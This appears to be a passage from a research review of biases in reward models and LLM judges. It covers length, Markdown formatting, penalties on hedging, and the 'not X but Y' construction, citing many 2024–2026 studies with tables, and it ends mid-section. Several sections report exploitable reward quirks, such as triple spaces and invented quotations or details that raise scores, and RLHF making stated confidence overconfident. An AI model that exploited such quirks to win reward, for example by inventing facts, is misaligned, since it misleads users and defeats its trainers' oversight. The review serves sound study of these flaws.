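Even a model that penalizes padding in mathematics can give higher scores to long answers overall. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found a rank correlation between length and reward of 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for Skywork-V2-8B. These figures pool answers to different questions, so they partly reflect which questions call for long answers. When they compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. Some older reward models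 generally favor longer answers, but whether newer ones favor longer or shorter answers depends on the model and the task.

The tests that developers use to choose reward models may contribute to the reversal. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for superficial features that separate winning from losing answers in RewardBench 2. In the benchmark's Focus section, length and formatting were the main signs of a losing answer. A reward model that penalized long, heavily formatted answers would have an advantage there, whether or not it could assess their content. In the section on factual accuracy, Markdown headers helped separate winning from losing answers.

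### Finding features in the raters' choices

Edited pairs can test only the features that researchers think to test. Researchers can find ideas for more features in the preference data itself. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for recurring differences between paired answers in seven datasets, without choosing the features in advance.

They first converted the two answers in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its input using only a few features at a time. This one had 32 features for each dataset and used about four per pair. A language model described what five pairs in which a feature was strong had in common, and another checked the description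 against 300 new pairs. Finally, the researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

A few features per pair gave about two-thirds of the improvement over guessing that a full reward model achieved. In the LMArena votes, using headings, lists and bold type was associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher. That looks far larger than the small Markdown weights in LMSYS's style control, but LMSYS accounted for how strong each chatbot was, whereas Movva and colleagues controlled only for length. If stronger chatbots also format more, their strength explains some of the 19 points.

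Another of the datasets, Community Alignment, avoids this problem because one language model wrote all the answers. Its raters preferred bullet points, and using paragraphs instead lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points. Individual raters also differed more on this preference than on any other, and an estimated 18% of them preferred paragraphs.

Raters in different datasets sometimes had opposite preferences. An informal tone with jokes and emojis helped an answer in the LMArena votes but hurt it in PRISM, a dataset in which people discussed contentious subjects with chatbots. Developers often pool such datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture has to average the conflicting preferences unless it can predict from the question which one applies.

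The researchers stress that these are all correlations. They add that a reward model can learn a feature even if that feature does not cause people's choices. The method is therefore good for listing candidate features, which someone can then test with edited pairs.

### Automated search for unsuspected biases

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models both to propose features and to test them. They looked for features that raise a reward model's score even though a capable LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tends to prefer answers without them. They counted a feature A as a bias if R(A), the average change in reward when an answer gains the feature, was above 0 and J(A), the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the feature, was below 0.5.

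The search ran separately on 20 topics, such as Python debugging or brainstorming ideas for TikTok videos:

1. Several small language models answer questions on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model then suggests features that seem more common in the high-scoring ones.
2. A language model adds each suggested feature to a batch of answers, changing as little else as possible, and the researchers compute R(A) and J(A).
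3. The candidates that best combine a high R(A) with a low J(A) survive.
4. A language model writes four variations on each survivor, and the search returns to the second step.

After five rounds, the researchers tested the remaining candidates on new questions with three rewriting models. They also removed duplicates and kept only the candidates they considered undesirable, which left 17 from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of questions, 10 of the 17 held up for both the reward model and the judge.

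Before the search, the researchers checked seven kinds of formatting with Skywork-V2-8B, the same reward model that penalized wordy math answers. Across a broad mixture of 512 prompts, the model favored only bold type. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favored lists. Readers following instructions often want numbered steps, so the model may have learned when lists are appropriate. Bharadwaj and colleagues, by contrast, found an 89.5% skew toward structure in earlier Skywork models. The later model may have a weaker preference for lists, but the earlier experiment also used a looser instruction, which asked for a "more structured" answer and could have reorganized the whole text.

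The search's oddest discovery was that the model often gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. One sampled answer contained a typo, which led to a series of increasingly specific guesses:

| Round | Candidate feature | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
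| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

A search that stopped at the first guess would have found only that the reward model penalizes typos, and would have missed its preference for triple spaces. That preference appeared on most, but not all, of the conversational topics. None of the sampled answers originally had triple spaces, so a policy might never produce them during training.

On questions about plausible but fictitious events, the search found that Skywork-V2-8B rewarded short, unsourced quotations attributed to a named official or agency. The researchers then wrote a broader test by hand, in which the rewriting models added false but believable details about the event. These details raised rewards by 2.52 points on average, a lead that corresponds to winning 93% of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry formula. The judge preferred the version with invented details in only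 16% of pairs.

Inventing facts changes an answer's content, so this is not strictly a form bias. In the examples that Wang and colleagues give for the quotation feature, many of the original answers were a single unhelpful sentence, such as a statement that the chatbot could not verify a change to a video game. The edited version kept that sentence and added a quotation attributed to the game's developer. A milder explanation for part of the effect may be that the reward model favored the appearance of substance in a nearly empty answer. That would still be a serious fault, because when a question is about an event that never happened, an answer that gives little information is often the right one.

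Because the search uses an LLM judge as its standard, it also cannot find a bias that the judge shares. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 favors flattery or vague answers, as earlier judges did, the search would discard those candidate biases.

### When an edit changes more than its target

All of these experiments depend on the quality of the rewrites, and some of the published examples change more than the feature being tested. To illustrate length, Bharadwaj and colleagues expand a sentence about the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and a mention of the hormone cortisol, and it uses a good deal of jargon. In their example of vagueness, the specific answer is in prose, while the vague one is a series of labeled points. A preference model that chose the vague answer might have done so because of the layout.

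The structure results have another possible problem. The paper's appendix gives the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that instruction, both versions in a pair may have contained lists.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter test by adding a feature to the lower-scoring of two answers and removing it from the higher-scoring one. In one example, the question is "Why can cattle fly?" and the feature is answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring answer was confused and seemed to say that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, but that edit also supplied the correct answer. The opposite edit is more informative because it left the answer's claims much the same. Moving the statement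 that cattle cannot fly from the start of a good answer to the end of its explanation lowered the score from 7.06 to 5.75.

Many plausible explanations fail when both changes have to work. When He and colleagues asked GPT-4o why a reward model had scored one answer above another, its explanations passed in both directions only 35–38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Training a language model to give such explanations raised the figure to 38–48%. People who infer a reward model's preferences from its highest-scoring answers are probably often wrong too.

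Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 mini grade whether each pair differed only in the intended feature, and most pairs received 9 or 10 out of 10. But GPT-5 mini had also made some of the rewrites, so it might overlook changes it tends to make itself. To save money, Wang and colleagues compared the original answer with a single rewrite. They used three rewriting models, which guards against the quirks of any one model but not against changes they all tend to make, such as fixing typos. Double rewriting was meant to solve that problem.

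Some features are easier to change in isolation than others. Removing bold type requires only deleting the asterisks around a word, and in the published examples of triple spacing every word stays the same, so a careless rewrite is unlikely to explain those results. Turning a paragraph into a list usually means rewording some of its sentences. Adding jargon or making an answer vague means rewriting nearly all of it, so a difference in score could come from many things besides the jargon or vagueness.

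## Confidence and hedging: how scores change when an answer admits doubt

Hedging is easier to test than jargon or vagueness, because a researcher can put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer and change nothing else. Deciding what score the hedged answer deserves is harder, because a hedge tells readers how far to trust an answer, and whether that helps them depends on whether the answer is right.

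### Four versions of one answer

Fein and colleagues set out how a reward model that can judge the subject should rank four versions of an answer, from best to worst:

1. correct and direct
2. correct and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct

Hedging should lower the score of a correct answer, because it prompts the reader to check the answer needlessly, and raise the score of a wrong one, because it warns the reader. But a wrong answer should never score higher than a correct one.

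They tested the same five reward models as in their experiment with padded math answers. The questions came from four benchmarks covering grade-school math (GSM8K), academic subjects (MMLU), factual questions with plausible wrong answers (PlausibleQA) and a mixture of reasoning tasks (BigBench). The direct version was one sentence, "The answer is" followed by the answer, and the hedged version added the phrase about not being sure before it. The table shows the unweighted average of their results across the four benchmarks.

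| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |

A sound reward model would score above 50% in the first column of figures, but all five score well below it. Of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, only AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA showed the right preference, choosing the hedged wrong answer in 62.6% of cases.

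Fein and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 22.6%, which is in percentage points because it is the mean of the table's last column. The table implies that average accuracy fell from about 66% to 44%, a relative loss of about a third. At 44%, a correct answer with a hedge scores below a direct wrong answer more often than above it. DeBERTa's loss is small partly because its accuracy without any hedges was already close to chance.

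Suppose a hedge lowers the reward by a when the answer is right and raises it by b when the answer is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being right, hedging raises the expected reward when (1 − p)b > pa, or equivalently when p < b/(a + b). If a and b are equal, this happens whenever the answer is more likely wrong than right. But if hedging also lowers the score of wrong answers, b is negative and hedging always lowers the expected reward, however likely the answer is to be wrong.

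The test used only one strong hedge and one-sentence answers, in which the hedge can be more than half the text. A single "probably" in a page of explanation may lower the score much less.

### Plain statements score highest

An earlier paper, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), found the penalty in the DeBERTa model. The model scored replies to questions about capital cities that began with one of 30 common openers. Plain openers scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86.

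Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 5.9 points means that the plain version would win more than 99% of the time. Fein and colleagues found a much weaker preference in the same model, which scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged one in only about two-thirds of cases. The results probably differ because Zhou and colleagues, by their own description, scored only the opener, such as "I think it's", with no capital named. Their figures rank ways of starting a sentence and are a poor guide to how much a hedge lowers a complete answer's score.

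Plain answers scored highest. Emphatic answers scored 3.2 points lower, and hedged answers scored 2.7 points below emphatic ones.

Zhou and colleagues then looked at four preference datasets used to train this reward model, one of them synthetic. Hedges were slightly more common in rejected texts than in chosen ones (5.02% compared with 4.47%), and so were emphatic phrases (2.95% compared with 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones, but they chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones.

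The evidence that reward models and raters penalize doubt is much clearer than the evidence that they favor emphasis, so it is misleading to say that they simply like confidence. Training on such preferences would probably produce flat statements with no sign of doubt and few declarations of certainty.

Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine chatbots from 2023. Without special instructions, only 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When the prompts asked for one, six of the nine models used significantly more emphatic phrases than hedges. A reward that ranks plain statements first, emphatic ones second and hedged ones last would encourage both the plain answers and the emphatic phrasing. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the base models tended to hedge, while the versions trained with RLHF tended to use emphatic phrases. The RLHF versions had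 also received other training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

Optimization could amplify even the raters' small preference for plain texts. If "9% less often" means that hedged texts won 45.5% of their comparisons with plain ones, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 would cut hedging from 10% of answers to about 2%.

But the records don't show that raters disliked the hedges themselves. Writers hedge when they are unsure, and unsure writers are wrong more often. 53% of the chatbots' emphatic answers were correct, compared with 32% of their hedged ones. If the texts in the preference datasets followed a similar pattern, raters may have rejected some hedged texts because they were worse.

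The loss of hedges hurts readers because people seem to take a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants the beginning of an AI system's reply to a hard question about a capital city and asked whether they would rely on it or look up the answer. Participants relied on 89% of emphatic replies, 86% of plain ones and about 10% of hedged ones.

In a longer game of 50 rounds, participants learned after each choice whether the system had been right. When it was emphatic about correct answers and hedged wrong ones, they made the right choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five emphatic wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, even though the system's confidence now matched its accuracy. A group that instead saw five hedged correct answers did worse at first, at 66%, but then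 recovered to 98%. Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude careless participants. Still, the difference suggests that misplaced confidence reduces people's accuracy for longer than misplaced doubt does.

### The same answer with a different confidence score

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took better and worse answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. Without rewording the answers, they added a line giving the writer's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. One copy of each answer had a random confidence score from 7 to 10, and the other had a random score from 0 to 3. An added instruction explained the scale.

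The researchers report results for ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model, and for Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a chatbot trained with DPO, which can serve as a reward model because the DPO formula assigns a reward to any answer. Given two copies of the same answer, both models consistently favored the one with the high confidence score, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its original pair. When the researchers gave the worse answer a high confidence score and the better answer a low one, the models chose the worse answer much more often than before.

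This is about as controlled as an edited pair can be, since only a number changes. But chatbots rarely end their answers with a confidence score, and the worse answer in a RewardBench pair isn't always false. It may be accurate but less helpful than the other answer, and a writer could reasonably be confident in it.

Leng and colleagues also asked chatbots to state their confidence in their answers to common-sense questions. Before preference training, the models gave a wide range of confidence scores, but after RLHF or DPO they mostly gave scores near the top. When the researchers trained models themselves, standard RLHF generally made answers more accurate but made the stated confidence a worse guide to accuracy.

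Newer reward models are somewhat sensitive to whether confidence is deserved. Fein and colleagues attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" to correct answers and recorded which earned the highest reward. A sound reward model would favor "high" on questions where it can pick out the correct answer and a lower label where it can't. The rank correlation between the favored label and the model's success at picking the correct answer was 0.35 for Skywork-V2-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 0.18 and 0.07 for the two Qwen-based models, and about zero for DeBERTa.

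### LLM judges

LLM judges often penalize hedges too, even when their only task is to say whether an answer is correct. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges in two ways. In one test, the judge saw a question and a reference answer, and marked a chatbot's answer correct or incorrect. In the other, it had to pick the correct answer from a pair. GPT-4o added emphatic or hedging phrases to the answers, and people checked the results.

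The middle columns of the table give the share of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge marked as correct. The last two columns give the share of pairs in which the judge picked the correct answer, first with both answers plain and then with only the correct one hedged.

| Judge | Plain | Emphatic | Hedged | Pair, both plain | Pair, correct answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
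| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Most judges ranked answers in the same order as the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested, with plain answers first and hedged answers last. GPT-4-turbo was the exception when it scored single answers, but it was also less accurate at comparing pairs when the correct answer was hedged. Stronger judges were generally less affected, although GPT-4o rejected about a fifth of the correct answers it had accepted without the hedge.

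Nine people did the single-answer task on a sample of 100 items, with three people for each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. People can evidently ignore a hedge when they have the reference answer and know that only correctness counts. Raters who compare chatbot answers usually have no reference answer and aren't judging correctness alone.

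The penalty for hedging can be large enough to reverse a comparison between chatbots. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. After researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%.

All of these judges are now old, but a later test found the same tendency in the grading of job interviews. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, had seven language models score answers to interview questions on a five-point scale. Each answer came in a confident version and a hedged version with the same content. All seven models scored the hedged versions lower, with an average of 2.610 compared with 3.276 for the confident ones, a reduction of about 20%. The abstract gives 25.6%, which is close to the gap as a share of the lower score.

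The models' written reasons didn't always cite hedging as the problem. Kharchenko and colleagues found complaints about a lack of detail in 60 of 66 assessments of hedged interviews and 53 of 66 assessments of confident ones. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it could also mean that the hedged tone led the models to find fault with the content. The study had no human interviewers for comparison, so we can't tell whether people would have been equally harsh.

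Judges can recognize a hedge more reliably than they can tell whether it is justified. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 language models compare pairs of answers overall and on 87 separate qualities. When two judges disagreed about which answer was better, they still agreed 92.7% of the time about which one hedged more, but only 62.6% of the time about which was better calibrated, meaning that its confidence better matched its accuracy. These figures exclude comparisons in which either judge gave no clear verdict or changed it when the answers swapped places. The judges also differed widely in how much weight calibration had in their overall choices. A judge that can't verify an answer may rely on the hedge instead, because it is easy to see.

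Written grading instructions can also discourage hedging. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) lists the criteria that the Chinese company Moonshot used to grade its model's answers during reinforcement learning. The clarity criterion calls for "a single, well-defined answer" when the user expects a choice. "Probably the second one" would satisfy that wording, but a grader could easily take it as a reason to prefer "The second one". When a question has no clear answer, the criterion discourages the chatbot from saying so.

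### When a penalty on hedging is fair

A defender of reward models could reply that hedging is often a real fault. If a chatbot can reliably name the capital of France, adding that it isn't entirely sure understates its reliability and wastes the reader's time. Raters are right to mark such an answer down, and the ranking Fein and colleagues propose also places it lower. A lower score for a hedged correct answer therefore doesn't by itself show a form bias. This also limits what one can conclude from the interview experiment, where the answers were good and the hedges arguably unnecessary.

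Penalizing hedges is harder to defend when the answer is wrong, because a warning on a wrong answer is useful. But a reward model might penalize the hedge because it misclassifies the wrong answer as correct. The penalty would then come from gaps in its knowledge of the subject rather than a bias against hedging.

Fein and colleagues tested this explanation by separating the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one from those on which it scored the wrong answer higher. In the second group, hedging the correct answer should raise its score, because the model rates that answer as the worse one. The table shows how often each model scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version, averaged over the four benchmarks.

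| Reward model | When it ranked the answers correctly | When it ranked them wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-8B | 97.9% | 94.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 96.6% | 91.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 98.8% | 90.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 94.7% | 74.0% |
| DeBERTa | 69.8% | 54.0% |

If the penalty came from the models' estimates of which answer is correct, the last column would be below 50%. It is above 90% for the three Skywork models, so they penalize the hedge almost regardless of which answer they score higher. This is the best evidence that the penalty is mostly a bias against the hedge's wording.

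AllenAI-Llama-8B's preference for direct answers varied widely between benchmarks, which its average doesn't show. On PlausibleQA, it preferred the direct version 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly and only 23.5% when it had not, as a sound reward model should. On the math questions, it preferred the direct version over 99% of the time in both cases. A reward model can evidently learn to treat hedges sensibly in one subject without doing so in another.

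Giving the judge a reference answer is another way to separate bias from a fair penalty. If the judge has the correct answer and is told to grade only correctness, a hedge should not change the score, and the human graders were able to grade this way. However, some of the added phrases were strong. One answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a strict grader might treat as a refusal.

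Both designs need questions with a known correct answer. On a disputed point of history or an uncertain medical prognosis, removing the hedge may make the answer wrong. To test reward models in such cases, researchers would need questions on which experts agree about how uncertain the answer is, with replies that express too little doubt, too much, and about the right amount.

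## The "not X but Y" construction: several kinds of evidence on one figure of speech

A contrast construction does not weaken a claim the way a hedge does. Its common forms include "not X but Y", "X rather than Y", "X, not Y" and "it's not X, it's Y". In the additive form, "not only X but Y", the writer accepts X and adds Y.

The device is ancient. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, traces one kind back to Cicero, who told the Senate that the conspirator Catiline was still alive, then corrected himself with the stronger claim that Catiline was even coming to the Senate. Rhetoricians call this return to correct a statement epanorthosis. Oremus (2026), in *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious*, suggests that if *Julius Caesar* came out today, people might accuse Shakespeare of using AI because the play uses contrasts so freely ("not in our stars, but in ourselves").

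A contrast is useful when the reader might otherwise believe X. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O". If a user has just reported that a faster processor didn't help, this sentence answers an open question. If nobody has mentioned the processor, it raises an idea only to dismiss it. If the answer has already ruled the processor out, it repeats a point. The words are the same in all three cases, so counting phrases can show that a writer uses many contrasts, but not how many were needed.

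### How far the construction has spread

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) compares 4,744 natural language processing papers from 2019, before writing with language models was common, with 1,821 from January to September 2026. The table gives uses per 1,000 words.

| Phrase | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| rather than | 0.134 | 0.993 |
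| instead of | 0.165 | 0.105 |
| as opposed to | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| X, not Y | 0.049 | 0.201 |
| not X but Y | 0.097 | 0.126 |
| not only X but Y | 0.079 | 0.119 |

"Rather than" became seven times as frequent. It partly replaced its synonyms, "instead of" and "as opposed to", but the three phrases together still more than tripled. The rise of "X, not Y" is probably steeper than the table shows. The counts come from an automatic search, and only 38% of the 2019 matches for that pattern were real contrasts, compared with 94% of the 2026 matches. Correcting for this gives roughly a tenfold increase.

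The researchers also had language models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. In 200 real papers from 2019, "rather than" appeared 0.11 times per 1,000 words. In the versions by OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it appeared 0.08 times, but the much newer GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol used it 1.62 and 1.98 times. Three recent Claude models, given a smaller set of 2019 papers, used it between 0.72 and 0.89 times. At least in this kind of writing, models' heavy use of the phrase is recent and not limited to one company.

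Other counts also show the construction becoming more common. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), which draws on 490,000 English web pages, found that "it's not just X, it's Y" and similar phrases rose from 0.87 per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 to 2.36 at the start of 2026, which is still only about one use in 4,200 words. *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it* (Liebergall, 2026) reports that *Barron's* found such phrasing in 49 documents from large American companies in 2023 and in 208 in 2025. The phrasing doesn't prove that AI wrote these documents. The brokerage Schwab told *Barron's* that a person had written the sentence it was asked about.

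*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 human articles with articles that nine models wrote on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrases, a broad group that includes "rather than" and "not simply", about 12 times as often as the human writers. Claude Opus 5 used a different contrast, "less like a … and more like", about 105 times as often as they did. Counting a single phrase is therefore a poor way to measure how much a model relies on contrast.

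The overuse also seems to depend on genre. Boggia counted emphatic contrasts in texts by three Claude models and in human texts of the same kinds. In speeches, the models used 33.5 per 10,000 words and the human speakers used 14.9. In informal answers to questions, the models used 1.3 and people used 8.2. Boggia calls these results suggestive, because neither would remain statistically significant after a correction for testing seven genres, and the human speeches were from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

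### Contrasts that nobody needed

Peng and colleagues studied the Mandarin equivalent, *bushi X, ershi Y*, in 5,285 answers from five commercial models. The construction was between 2.5 times (GLM) and 9.2 times (DeepSeek) as frequent in the models' answers as in a collection of human writing. The exact multiples are uncertain because the human writers were responding to different prompts and the human rate is based on only 38 uses.

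To find out how many of the models' contrasts were needed, the researchers sorted 307 of them with a decision tree:

1. Is the contrast defective? It is if it says something false, attributes a view to someone who does not hold it, or makes the passage hard to interpret.
2. If it is not defective, does it really reject X and put Y in its place?
3. Does anything in the context, apart from the contrast itself, give a reason to bring up X?
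4. Does rejecting X settle something that was still open?

A contrast that passes every test is "substantive". One that fails any of the last three tests but is not defective is "optional", meaning correct but unnecessary.

Only four of the 307 were defective, while 162, or 52.8%, were optional. Of the optional ones, 74 rejected an alternative that had not come up, 86 repeated a point or settled nothing, and the other two failed the second test. The 86 tended to come late, with half of them in the last 14% of the answer, where chatbots often sum up.

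In the human texts, 11 of 33 contrasts were optional, a lower share than in the models' texts, though the sample is small. If each model's share of optional uses matched the overall share, the models would still use the construction 1.2 to 4.3 times as densely as people do after every optional use was deleted. Models therefore seem to make both justified and gratuitous corrections more often than people do.

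Claude Sonnet 5.5 applied the tree, and people then reviewed its labels. Two annotators trained in linguistics independently labeled 100 cases and agreed on 77. Because the two labels were used about equally often, they would have agreed on about 50 by chance. The 52.8% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of a somewhat subjective quantity.

Zamaraeva and colleagues asked more directly whether the English phrase "rather than" annoys readers. Two of the researchers labeled 1,000 uses of it without knowing which paper each came from. One found 1.6% of the 2019 uses and 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying. The other found none annoying from 2019 and 8.3% from 2026.

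They seldom agreed on which ones. Of the 116 uses from the main 2026 sample that annoyed at least one of them, only 13 annoyed both. A paper full of contrasts may still annoy nearly everyone. If each use independently annoys a reader with probability p, the chance that a paper with k uses contains an annoying one is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The median 2026 paper uses the construction six times, so the chance that at least one use would annoy the first annotator is 1 − 0.885⁶, or about 52%. Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that 51% of 2026 papers contain a use that would annoy the first annotator and 42% contain one that would annoy the second.

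The uses that annoyed the annotators tended to praise the chosen alternative and disparage the rejected one, as in "meaningful signals rather than artifacts". Contrasts in which the author declines to make a stronger claim, such as "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism", also annoyed them more often, though this was much clearer for the first annotator than for the second. Both annotators helped write the paper and expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more. They couldn't see each sentence's source, which kept them from applying that expectation directly, but other signs of recent writing may have revealed that some sentences were from 2026.

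### What raters chose

Raters' choices might explain why models produce so many of these contrasts, even if readers find many of them unnecessary or annoying. Zamaraeva and colleagues examined four datasets that developers have used to train open models, and estimated how much each phrase changes the odds that an answer is chosen, holding length constant. A figure above 1 means that answers with the phrase are chosen more often. GPT-4 judged the answers in UltraFeedback and GPT-4o those in the Tülu 3 data, while people judged the answers in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3.

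| Phrase | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not only X but Y | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| rather than | 1.37 | 1.24 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| X, not Y | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 0.90 |
| not X but Y | 1.06 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| instead of | 1.23 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Only "not only X but Y" was favored in all four. Plain "not X but Y" did worst with GPT-4o, where its figure of 0.81 means an answer with the phrase won about 45% of the time against an otherwise similar answer without it. Every figure for the human raters is above 1, though some only slightly. People also rewarded "rather than" more than the LLM judges did, so the habit can't be blamed on those judges alone.

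The human figures for "rather than" are large enough to matter. The odds ratio of 1.24 is almost the same as the 1.25 in the earlier worked example, which was enough to raise a feature from 10% of answers to about half at β = 0.1.

These are still correlations, and the analysis controlled only for length. The Tülu 3 answers came from 24 models, so the models' strength may be confounded with their use of contrasts, as it was with length in the leaderboard votes. Careful answers may also contain more contrasts because they address more misconceptions.

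The Mandarin evidence is weaker still. Peng and colleagues found the construction in 86 chosen and 75 rejected answers among 271,958 pairs in the Tülu 3 data, and in 253 chosen and 200 rejected answers among 376,910 pairs in the data for OLMo 2, another open model. After they adjusted for length and the share of Chinese text, the odds ratios were 0.947 and 1.040, and both confidence intervals included 1. The two datasets also share most of their prompts, so their agreement before the adjustment adds little evidence.

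### One sentence in three versions

Edited pairs can better isolate the effect of the phrase itself. Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences containing "rather than" from real papers and made two edited versions of each. One deleted "rather than" and the alternative that followed. For the other, Claude Opus 5.5 replaced the rejected alternative with a clause of the same length that made no contrast. Four reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family then scored each version as a chatbot's reply to a request for the next sentence of the paper.

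The second version is needed because deleting a clause also makes a sentence shorter and less informative. If a reward model simply gives higher scores to longer text, the version with the replacement clause should score as high as the original. The table shows the average differences in score.

| Reward model | Original minus deleted | Replacement minus deleted | Original minus replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
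| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 |

Between 54% and 70% of the gain came from having more text. Someone comparing only the original and the deleted version would have attributed the whole gain to the contrast. The rest of the gain remained after controlling for the added text, and each reward model scored the original above the replacement in about 70% of sentences. The text's sentiment didn't explain this gap.

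It is less clear that the contrast explains this advantage. The original clause is part of its paper's argument, whereas a language model wrote the replacement to a fixed word count and without drawing a contrast, so some replacements may have been less relevant. With only one replacement per sentence, the experiment can't separate the effect of the contrastive form from the effect of the rejected alternative's content. In the 2019 sentences, the original's advantage over the replacement was clear for only two of the four models.

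For three of the four reward models, the clause also raised the score more in sentences that annoyed the first annotator than in sentences that did not. No such difference appeared for the second annotator. If the first annotator's reaction is typical of careful readers, these models' form bias is strongest where the phrase does the most harm, but one annotator is weak evidence for that.

In a different test, Peng and colleagues used five reward models to compare the original Mandarin sentence with a reordered version ("Y, not X") and with one that kept only Y. Where the decision tree had classed the contrast as optional, FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias preferred the original to the reordered version in 68–77% of pairs, excluding ties. ArmoRM preferred the original less strongly, and InternLM2 preferred the reordered version.

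Both versions in that comparison reject X, so the result shows a taste for a certain order of words and says nothing about whether the models like contrasts at all. The version that keeps only Y is more relevant to that question. The researchers compared it with the original in a subset of answers where another language model had given both versions identical marks on general quality:

| Reward model | Original preferred to the reordered version | Original preferred to the version with only Y |
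|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 78% | 68% |
| Skywork | 73% | 69% |
| OffsetBias | 73% | 53% |
| ArmoRM | 55% | 69% |
| InternLM2 | 36% | 54% |

These percentages exclude ties, and each is based on only 41 to 57 pairs. Three models preferred answers that kept the contrast, but they aren't the same three that preferred the original order. OffsetBias preferred "not X, but Y" to "Y, not X" but showed little preference between keeping and deleting the rejection of X. Deleting the contrast also shortens the answer, and this test didn't add a replacement clause to control for length.

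### Judges that overlook whether a contrast is needed

A preference for contrasts would do little harm if it applied only where they were useful. Peng and colleagues checked whether it did, using two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol. Each judge compared the original answer with the edited one in both orders. A strong preference for the original scored 1, a weak one 0.75, a tie 0.5, a weak preference for the edited answer 0.25, and a strong one 0.

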